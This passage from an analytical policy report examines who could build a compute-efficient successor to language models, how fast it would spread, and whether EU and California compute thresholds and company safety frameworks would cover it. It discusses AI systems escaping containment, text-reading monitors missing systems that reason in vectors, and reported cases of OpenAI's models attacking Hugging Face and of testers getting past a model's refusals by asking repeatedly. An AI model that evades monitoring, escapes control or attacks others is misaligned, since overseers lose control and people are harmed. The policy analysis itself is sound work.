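That is about 5% for five groups, 63% for a hundred and practically 100% for a thousand.

### Where earlier breakthroughs came from

Deep learning fits Byrnes's picture best. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won an image recognition contest by a wide margin with a network they trained on two gaming graphics cards. Most of the field had paid little attention to neural networks until then. Google bought the three researchers' company a few months later.

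Since then, the biggest advances have come from rich companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) credits Google and OpenAI with modern LLMs based on the transformer, the scaling laws that guide their training, and the first reasoning models. Of the four advances since 2010 on Alexander's list, only deep learning came from a university.

The transformer is a less clear case, though. Its inventors worked at Google, but they trained their best translation model in three and a half days on one machine with eight chips, which many universities could have afforded. They also built on attention, which an academic group including Yoshua Bengio had introduced for translation in 2014. Google's wealth helped mainly by bringing good researchers together and paying for the much larger models that followed.

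Epoch AI expects rich companies to keep this advantage. They spend most of their compute on experiments, and a new idea often needs many experiments before anyone knows whether it works at scale. They also pay junior research scientists more, around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. But poorer groups lose less when a risky idea fails. DeepSeek, for example, developed a cheaper form of attention and the group scoring method behind its reasoning model.

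This record is weaker evidence against Byrnes than it first seems. Most recent advances were improvements to LLMs, and researchers need a lot of compute to show that such an improvement matters. They wouldn't need that much for a method that worked on a few chips. Small groups have also produced several of the closest rivals to the transformer. Two university researchers invented Mamba, and one independent developer started RWKV. But neither design has clearly surpassed the transformer, so these examples show that outsiders can produce good new designs but not that they can produce a new paradigm.

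François Chollet has argued that OpenAI delayed AGI by perhaps five to ten years, because its success led companies to stop publishing their best research and drew attention away from everything except LLMs. If he is right, a plateau in LLM progress would lead many more people to look for alternatives. Some would be outsiders, but the largest companies would have the most researchers to reassign.

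### Who could afford to train it

Byrnes doesn't explain his estimate of tens of thousands of actors, but it follows fairly naturally from his guess that training would take about a thousandth of the compute used for LLMs in 2022. At the 2025 price of roughly $200,000 for 3×10²³ FLOP, such a run would cost about $13,000. A graduate student with a small grant could pay for it, so skill would limit the number of actors more than money would.

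If the method needed 10²⁶ FLOP, one run would cost about $67 million at the same price. Large companies, governments and a few well-funded start-ups could afford that, but hardly anyone else. Most of the disagreement over the number of actors therefore comes from disagreement over how much compute the method would need.

Even a cheap method doesn't put everyone on an equal footing. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how the performance p of an AI model depends on the money i spent on training it:

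p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h converts money into calculations and improves with cheaper chips, while f_a converts calculations into performance and improves with better methods. Either improvement has what Pilz and colleagues call an access effect, in which more people can afford a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Either improvement also has a performance effect, in which everyone, including the biggest spenders, gets more performance for the same money. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the biggest spenders will usually discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones, and that others will get them later.

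That order depends on efficiency improving in steps. Suppose a dangerous ability would take 10²⁸ FLOP with today's methods. This is how the efficiency gain would determine who could reach it:

| Efficiency gain | Large company with 10²⁶ FLOP | Smaller company with 10²⁴ FLOP | Small group with 10²² FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 times | Yes | No | No |
| 10,000 times | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1,000,000 times | Yes | Yes | Yes |

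If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the large company can afford to build the system after two years, the smaller one after four and the small group after six. That leaves four years between the first system and the time when almost anyone can build one. If a single discovery brings the whole millionfold gain, all three can afford the system on the same day, and whoever learns the method first can build it first.

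Pilz and colleagues assume in their basic model that everyone learns about improvements at the same time, but acknowledge that this is unrealistic. They expect large companies, which increasingly keep their methods secret, to have the advantage. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and data in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. In Byrnes's scenario, a small group could have the advantage instead, since it might understand a method that the large companies had ignored.

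The large companies would still have far more chips. In the last row of the table, the large company has 10,000 times as much compute as it needs, so it could train a better system or run many more copies. Extra compute would improve the system unless performance reached a ceiling, as it has for programs that read handwritten digits, which have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s. Byrnes expects no such ceiling near human level, so on his assumptions a large company that learned the method in time could quickly overtake the group that invented it. Its advantage would be even larger if the method, like the transformer, brought bigger gains at larger scale, a pattern that Epoch AI describes.

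But a system can be dangerous without being the best. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. Similar tools might help someone design a biological weapon. A rich company can use its lead to build defences, but some attacks may be much easier to carry out than to defend against.

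### How quickly it would spread

Competitors have usually copied recent breakthroughs within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, several laboratories built reasoning models within months, in some cases with several times less compute. Epoch AI suggests that announcing a breakthrough may itself help competitors copy it, because researchers put more effort into something once they know it is possible.

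However, a copy can do well on tests before it is very useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's reasoning model, released in January 2025, for economically valuable work. They think the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, released about a year and a half later, can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

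Open-weight models give a more regular measure of how fast abilities spread. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the models. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap in overall ability was about as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag seems somewhat longer for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in 2026. On short tasks that each test a particular skill, GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were four months older. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. In 2025 the institute had measured lags of six to ten months. Epoch AI's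 *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate, from October 2026, that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on hacking.

These figures may make the copies look better than they are. The forum post *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. GLM-5.2 could still be only a few months behind, since closed models improved a lot in those months.

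The lag could be much longer or shorter for a new paradigm. The developers of open models already know roughly how to build an LLM, and they can train theirs on text written by a closed model. Epoch AI guesses that training on such text may cut the compute they need several-fold. A company that kept a new kind of AI entirely to itself would give competitors no outputs to learn from and no announcement to react to. An inventor who published the code would almost eliminate the lag.

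Publishing the trained weights would spread the system faster still, because people could use it without knowing how to train it. AISI notes that nobody can take a published model back, and that users can remove its safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused the institute's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

Wide access also helps defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's models attacked it in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

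A lag of four to seven months would be useful only if the first developer noticed the danger early in that period. It is also much shorter than two years, the longest Byrnes allows between the first impressive results and superintelligence. If the change took two years, several large companies would probably have the method before the end, whereas the inventors might be alone with it if the change took a few weeks. Byrnes's picture of a small, isolated group therefore depends heavily on his belief in a very sharp takeoff.

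### Who is looking for a new paradigm now

The best-known organisations that pursue alternatives don't look much like obscure hobbyists. Most of their founders have already worked at a large AI company.

| Organisation | Founder | What it wants to build |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta | World models that plan actions |
| World Labs | Fei-Fei Li, formerly of Google Cloud | Models of physical space |
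| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind | Agents that learn from experience |
| Ndea | François Chollet, formerly of Google, with Mike Knoop | Program search guided by neural networks |
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI, with two others | Superintelligence, with safety work alongside |
| LawZero | Yoshua Bengio, a university researcher | A predictor without goals |

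Some world-model companies have a lot of money. AMI Labs' billion-dollar round valued it at $3.5 billion, not counting the new money. World Labs raised $1 billion in February 2026, and General Intuition raised $134 million in October 2025, according to Observer's *Yann LeCun’s Paris A.I. Startup AMI Labs Raises Record $1B Seed Round* (2026).

AMI Labs combines research on small models with a large budget. It started with about a dozen employees, according to The Decoder's *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs*. In December 2025, LeCun and some of the engineers who joined him published VL-JEPA, a model with only 1.6 billion weights. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* says it roughly matched the best models with 2 billion weights at understanding images, while needing just over a third as many decoding operations. This is similar to the research Byrnes has in mind. But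 if one of the company's small models worked unexpectedly well, the company could afford about fifteen runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

The project also began inside Meta, with Mark Zuckerberg's support. LeCun told Observer that conditions became less favourable as Meta concentrated on catching up with its competitors. So a large company can start work on an unusual idea and still give it up.

It is uncertain whether AMI Labs will publish its best work. The company plans to prioritize releasing open-source code, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*, and LeCun opposes blocking open models in the name of safety. He worries more that a few companies in Silicon Valley and China will control the assistants people get their information from. However, the headline of a September 2026 TechCrunch report, repeated in ClawBeat's *World model companies are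 keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), suggests that world model companies are becoming more secretive too.

Chinese groups are also trying new designs. DeepSeek has worked on attention, and ByteDance has built the looped Ouro models. Both companies have published weights, so a new method from either might spread quickly.

### Whether they would be prepared

Several of these newcomers say safety is part of their purpose. Bengio set up LawZero because he considers today's training methods dangerous, and Sutskever's company is called Safe Superintelligence. AMI Labs' chief executive, Alex LeBrun, wants to serve fields where "reliability, controllability, and safety really matter".

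Byrnes isn't reassured by such language because, he says, almost everyone he can think of who is doing the most dangerous kind of research describes it in terms that appeal to people worried about safety, such as controllability, robustness or interpretability. He thinks these researchers are generally sincere but mistaken, and that they may persuade their colleagues and governments. A campaign against LLMs could help them, because they can agree that LLMs are bad and offer their own work as the answer. A volunteer at the campaign group PauseAI replied that the group opposes making AI more capable by any method.

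These words can also refer to different problems. A hospital needs a system that rarely makes mistakes, and a company can test for that. Byrnes worries about a system that is very good at pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend. LeCun isn't worried about human extinction, so his company could take reliability very seriously and spend little on the problem that worries Byrnes. A useful safety policy would specify which tests the developers must run before each larger training run, what results would make them stop, and who has the authority to stop them.

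Byrnes expects superintelligence to arrive while its developers are still experimenting with the new method, before they have released any product. If he is right, safety tests that begin shortly before a release would come too late. The researchers would have to isolate the system and watch it closely while it still looked like a toy.

Large companies might take over the work before it got that far. They follow the academic literature and hire from universities, and they can buy a whole team, as Google did after the image contest in 2012. World Labs (2026) announced in September that it had agreed to join the chip maker AMD, where Li will become chief scientist. Looping may be another example. OpenAI reportedly adopted it the year after Geiping and colleagues published their design, although nobody has shown that the company took the idea from them.

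If a frontier laboratory adopted the new method, it would have staff with experience of testing dangerous systems. It would also have some of the largest data centres in the world, so it might already have enough chips to run a million copies of a new system. A small group would have to find more chips first, which would give it a little time to notice a problem.

Experience doesn't guarantee containment either. OpenAI had safety staff, monitors, a written safety policy and years of work on LLMs when its models attacked Hugging Face. But investigators could read the models' reasoning afterwards. If a dozen researchers had a system that reasoned in vectors and nobody assigned to watch it, they might not discover that it had left their computers.

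A small group that noticed something alarming would have to decide whom to tell. A public warning detailed enough for others to check would also help them copy the method. If the group kept quiet, only its own members could look for mistakes. It could privately ask a government institute or a frontier laboratory for help, but it would have to trust that organisation with the method, and it would need to know whom to call before the system became dangerous.

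## Would laws and company safety rules written for language models still apply?

Laws on powerful AI models largely use training compute thresholds to determine whom they cover, and an efficient new method might never reach those thresholds. A small group that noticed something alarming in its new AI might then have no legal duty to tell anyone. Some rules also depend on abilities, such as writing text, that a new kind of AI might not have.

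### What the European Union counts as general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act puts special duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models. Its definition, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, covers a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition mentions self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its own data, only as one possible training method. Under this wording, a world model or a brain-like AGI could qualify as easily as an LLM.

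The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a quicker test, which fits LLMs much better. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. That amount of compute is typical of a model with a billion weights and a large dataset. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, the dataset would hold about

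10²³ / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 17 trillion tokens

The Commission looks at outputs because a model that can produce flexible content can usually do many different things. Freshfields, a law firm, says the guidelines treat the ability to generate language as a strong sign of generality. That is a sensible assumption about LLMs, but the guidelines could miss a very capable system that does not use language.

The closest example in the guidelines is a weather model. Weil's *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?* (2025), a law firm's guide, explains that a model trained on weather patterns with 10²⁴ FLOP isn't general-purpose if it can't generate text, speech, images or video. But a weather model also does only one kind of task, so the example doesn't settle whether a system that did many kinds of task without producing any of these would count as general-purpose.

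The test is only a guide. A model that fails it can still count as general-purpose if it is general enough, and one that passes may not count if its abilities are too narrow. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a start-up's lawyers would probably rely on them too.

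The test could also treat two similar world models differently. A model that shows its predictions as video in response to a written request would meet the test's output requirement. A model that predicts abstract summaries, as LeCun recommends, would not, even though its predictions are harder for people to inspect.

### The power to designate a smaller model

The AI Act places stricter duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the models could do serious harm across the EU. These developers must test their models (including with deliberate attacks), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

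Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with less computing power than the Act's threshold. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, provided the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. This is the part of the Act best suited to new architectures, because it lets officials respond to what a system can do.

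The Commission's power to designate models has two weaknesses. It covers only general-purpose models, so the Commission can't designate a system that falls outside that definition. Officials also have to find out that the system exists. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, but they have no such duty for models below that threshold.

The criteria for designation, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, start with the number of weights, the size or quality of the dataset and the training compute. Those measures could make an efficient new model look harmless. Later criteria, including how autonomously the model can act and what tools it can use, would better reflect its risk. The Commission has to weigh all the criteria together.

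The rules may also apply too late. The definition leaves out models used for research or prototyping before they go on the market. Weil says the rules also generally exclude models used only inside a company, unless a product or service depends on them or they affect people's rights. Byrnes expects superintelligence to appear while its developers are still experimenting. If he is right, a system could escape before the rules applied to it.

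### California's two thresholds

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's RAISE Act also targets developers of the largest models.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) starts from a definition of a "foundation model" as an AI model trained on a broad dataset, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. This definition doesn't require the model to use language. A company might argue that an AI that learned only from its own actions had no dataset, but a court could easily reply that a record of experience counts as a dataset.

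The compute threshold limits the law's coverage far more. SB 53 covers only "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anyone who trains one must publish basic information when releasing it and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

A developer must also publish and follow a safety framework if it and companies under common control had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. This requirement applies to systems that aren't on sale, which the EU's rules mostly don't cover.

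The revenue test would miss some well-funded companies. AMI Labs has raised over a billion dollars, enough to pay for several training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. If it trained such a model before it had much revenue, it would have to report incidents to California but would not need a safety framework. World Labs might meet the revenue test once it belongs to AMD, because AMD's revenue would count.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk suits any architecture. It covers risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm could come from a model helping someone make a weapon, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. But the law applies this definition only to models above the compute threshold.

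The lawmakers acknowledged this gap in a finding at the start of SB 53. It states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that new legislation may then be needed.

### A start-up with a new kind of AI

Suppose a Californian start-up with little revenue trains a world model on sensor data and sells it in California and the EU. Training uses 3×10²³ FLOP, which would have cost about $200,000 in 2025. The model can control robots, factory machines and computers, but it has no built-in way to produce language or pictures.

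| Rule | Does it apply? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Unclear | Enough compute and perhaps enough generality, but the wrong outputs |
| EU duties for systemic risk | Not automatically | 33 times too little compute, though the Commission could designate it if it counts as general-purpose |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | Depends on the use | These look at what a system does, such as whether it keeps a machine safe |
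| California's release information and incident reports | No | 333 times too little compute |
| California's safety framework and reports on internal use | No | Too little compute and too little revenue |
| California's voluntary incident reports on smaller models | No | The law encourages these only from developers that have also trained, or begun to train, a frontier model |

The first row is especially hard to judge because the start-up's model controls computers. A model that can press any key can type an email, so the Commission might say it generates language, while its developers might say it only operates a keyboard. The start-up couldn't avoid the question by selling only finished robots. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains that when a company builds its own general-purpose model into a system and sells the system, the law treats the model as on the market too.

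Even if the model counted as general-purpose, the basic duties would do little to prevent a loss of control. The start-up would have to document the model, give its customers the information they need, respect copyright and publish a summary of its training data. The documentation would have some value because it describes the architecture and training process. The EU's AI Office can ask to see it, and an official who read it might realise that this was a new kind of system.

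The start-up could avoid some of this work by releasing the model as free and open source, since such models are exempt from most of the documentation unless they pose systemic risk. The duties on copyright and training data would still apply. Open release would also be the fastest way for a dangerous model to spread.

California wouldn't require much more of a rich company that trained the same model. Google is well above SB 53's revenue threshold, but the law's duties concern frontier models, and this model uses too little compute to count as one. Byrnes guesses that human-level AGI would need even less, roughly 2×10²² FLOP, which is a fifth of the EU's basic threshold and one five-thousandth of California's.

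### Counting the compute of a system that keeps learning

The thresholds are harder to avoid if a system keeps learning after release, because the EU counts cumulative training compute and California's count includes later reinforcement learning and other material changes.

Suppose the start-up has 10,000 robots in use, and they all improve one shared model. If each adds 10¹⁴ FLOP of learning per second, the total grows by 10¹⁸ a second. The model would pass the EU's threshold for systemic risk after

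(10²⁵ − 3×10²³) / 10¹⁸ ≈ 9.7 million seconds

or about 16 weeks. It would reach California's 10²⁶ after a little over three years. If each robot instead kept its own separate copy, no copy would reach even 10²⁵ FLOP for about 3,000 years, although together the robots would have done just as much learning.

Customers could also take on a provider's legal duties without noticing. Under the EU guidelines, someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. For this model, a third is 10²³ FLOP. A customer whose 1,000 robots all improved one shared model would pass that limit in 12 days. The Commission presumably wanted to exempt customers who make small adjustments to an LLM, and it expects few of them to reach the limit.

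The compute threshold is also hard to apply to a system that learns by practising in a simulated world. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) says that compute used to generate training data counts towards the threshold but failed experiments don't. It is less clear whether running the simulated world would count as generating data. This could use more compute than the learning itself, so the answer might decide whether a model crosses the threshold.

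### Whether company frameworks would carry over

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish their own safety frameworks. If one of these companies made the breakthrough, its framework could matter more than the law, because the company can apply it to any system it builds.

Company safety frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger precautions. An AI that can give expert help with a biological weapon is dangerous whatever its architecture, so these thresholds should still apply to new kinds of AI. But a company also has to find out whether a system has crossed a threshold, protect people if it has, and explain why the protection is enough, and each of these steps can depend on the system being an LLM.

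A company's safety rules might set a threshold at the ability to carry out a cyberattack without human help. The company can test an LLM for this ability by giving it written instructions and access to a practice network. If a world model doesn't use language, testers would need another way to specify what to attack, and the model might fail only because they had set the goal badly.

The technical safeguards could be harder to replace than the laws and rules. Companies train LLMs to refuse harmful requests and use other LLMs to check their output. A system that acts through motor commands would receive no written requests to refuse, and a monitor that reads text would have nothing to check. Limits on what the system can reach would still work.

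A company that focused on securing its model's weights might protect the wrong thing. SB 53 requires frameworks to cover the security of unreleased weights, which makes sense when a training run costs tens of millions of dollars. If anyone could repeat the run for $200,000, a thief would gain more from a few pages describing the method. The company would have to control who knew the algorithm, and stopping researchers from taking that knowledge to their next job would be much harder than securing weights.

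The safety argument might also fail, for example if it relied on a model's written reasoning and the new system reasoned in vectors. A careful framework would include a rule for when an old argument stops applying. The safest rule would be to keep the system contained until the company has a new argument.

SB 53 helps a little, because it requires large developers to explain how they decide that a model has changed enough to need new disclosures, and to review their frameworks at least once a year. But the company makes that decision itself, so it could treat a new architecture as a minor upgrade, which is the mistake that worries Ruthenis. An annual review could also be too slow, because a method could go from unimpressive to superhuman in six months, between two reviews.

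### Changing the thresholds

Lawmakers could lower the compute thresholds once a more efficient method appeared. The AI Act already requires the Commission to adjust the 10²⁵ figure when changes in technology make that necessary. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but the legislature would have to pass them.

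A lower threshold would also cover many harmless models. If California moved its limit from 10²⁶ to 10²³ FLOP, the law would cover the start-up but also Olmo 3, which was trained with about ten times that much compute and isn't close to the frontier. A run of 10²³ FLOP cost only about $67,000 at 2025 prices, so the state might have to regulate university groups and hobbyists as well as companies. The Commission, by contrast, first considered 10²² FLOP for its basic test and then raised the figure tenfold, according to Bird & Bird.

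Lower compute thresholds are harder to enforce. AI Impacts points out that a government can find training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP far more easily than all those above 10²⁰, and that monitoring runs above any fixed threshold becomes harder as the world's supply of chips grows.

Regulators could avoid some of these problems by setting different thresholds for different methods. For example, they might set a lower limit for AI that learns mainly by acting and keep the existing one for text models. Companies would then argue over how to classify systems that mix methods. Officials would also need to know that the new method was more efficient before they could set its threshold, and they might learn this only after someone had used it.

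### Regulating companies instead of models

A law could instead cover every powerful system a large AI developer builds. California, for example, could require companies that already need a safety framework to apply it to all such systems, however little compute they used. A developer then couldn't escape the rules by changing the architecture, and the state would already know which companies to regulate.

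This would be most useful if an existing AI company made the breakthrough or quickly took it over. It would not cover a university group, and a revenue test would still miss a well-funded start-up with no product. Lawmakers could count spending on AI research instead of revenue, which would cover a company like AMI Labs. But they would have to set the threshold high enough to exclude ordinary businesses, and that would also exclude anyone who could train a powerful system for the price of a house.

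### Triggers based on what a system can do

Rules could also apply when a system shows a dangerous ability, so that nobody has to guess how much compute the next paradigm will need. The Commission's power to designate models works partly in this way.

Someone has to run the tests, but a developer that the law doesn't cover has no duty to test its system, and without a test nobody knows whether the law should cover it. Governments could require basic tests from everyone who trains a general system above a low compute threshold, and reserve the expensive duties for those whose systems do well. This would still miss systems trained with even less compute, and it would make many small developers test models that could never score high enough to trigger the expensive duties.

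Developers also want to know whether a rule will cover them before they start a project. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that developers can apply before training begins. A compute threshold meets all these criteria, while a capability trigger meets almost none. The state's review may therefore favour compute thresholds, the kind of rule that a new paradigm is most likely to make ineffective.

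Incident reporting rules would be easier to extend to new architectures. California could require any developer to report an AI that escaped its control, and companies whose systems stayed under control would have almost nothing to do. Such a report would come after the escape, so it would help much more if early systems made small, survivable mistakes than if the first serious incident involved a system that nobody could stop.

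### Whether compute limits would hasten the new paradigm

Some proposals go beyond disclosure and would cap the size of training runs. One of Byrnes's commenters argued that a cap would bring AGI closer, because labs that couldn't build bigger models would have to look for better methods.

AI Impacts doubts that a cap on the size of training runs would shift much effort to improving algorithms. Companies already have strong reasons to improve their algorithms, and the people who build larger training runs may not be able to switch to inventing new methods. Some improvements also appear only at large scale, so a cap could stop researchers from finding them.

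Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, studied which improvements would survive a limit on hardware. They measured the gain from a new method as

compute the old method needs / compute the new method needs

for the same performance. In small language models, a group of methods that should help at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5. Methods that should help mainly at large scale made the smallest models worse and roughly broke even in somewhat larger ones. Sanderson and colleagues put the transformer in the group that needs scale. They conclude that hardware limits can't stop all progress but could slow some of the biggest advances.

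DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train on Nvidia H800s. Meta's Llama 3.1, which performs similarly or worse, took 30.8 million on better chips. American export controls restricted DeepSeek's access to the best chips, so the example shows that a company can advance despite such limits. It doesn't show that the limits caused the advance, and DeepSeek was still building an LLM.

A cap would therefore be most useful against a successor that, like the transformer, needed large computers to perform well. It would hardly affect the method that Byrnes expects, and it could do harm if it pushed even a few good researchers towards that method. Laws that only require disclosure give companies much less reason to switch, because the paperwork is cheap compared with a training run costing tens of millions of dollars.

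If a government suddenly lifted a cap after someone had found a better method, companies could immediately apply that method at a much larger scale. AI Impacts suggests raising the cap gradually, or auditing large training runs for safety instead of capping them. It also warns that a strict cap in the United States alone could drive developers abroad or let foreign rivals overtake them.

### Restricting the research itself

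If a dangerous system needed very few chips, a law that regulated only compute would come too late, and governments would have to control the knowledge of how to build it. MIRI has proposed an international treaty that would restrict both large training runs and research on algorithms.

Byrnes is as worried about the next paradigm as MIRI is, but he thinks regulation of small-scale research is so unlikely that it is hardly worth discussing. He notes that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, but it spread anyway, and courts struck down the restrictions as unconstitutional. He also thinks ten data-centre chips would be almost impossible to track.

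His own account suggests one reason for a little more hope. If progress depends on researchers who build on each other's published work, governments could slow it down without finding every private experiment. Most researchers care about their careers, so universities, conferences and funding agencies could discourage the riskiest research by declining to support it. This would work better against a method that needed many separate contributions than against one that a small group could finish alone.

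Someone would still have to decide which research to forbid. Nobody knows what the missing idea is, and a paper on how the cortex learns might help doctors, safety researchers and the inventors of AGI. A broad ban would also stop work on designs meant to be safer, such as Scientist AI. Narrowing the ban would require describing the dangerous method closely enough for people to recognise it, which could help someone build it.
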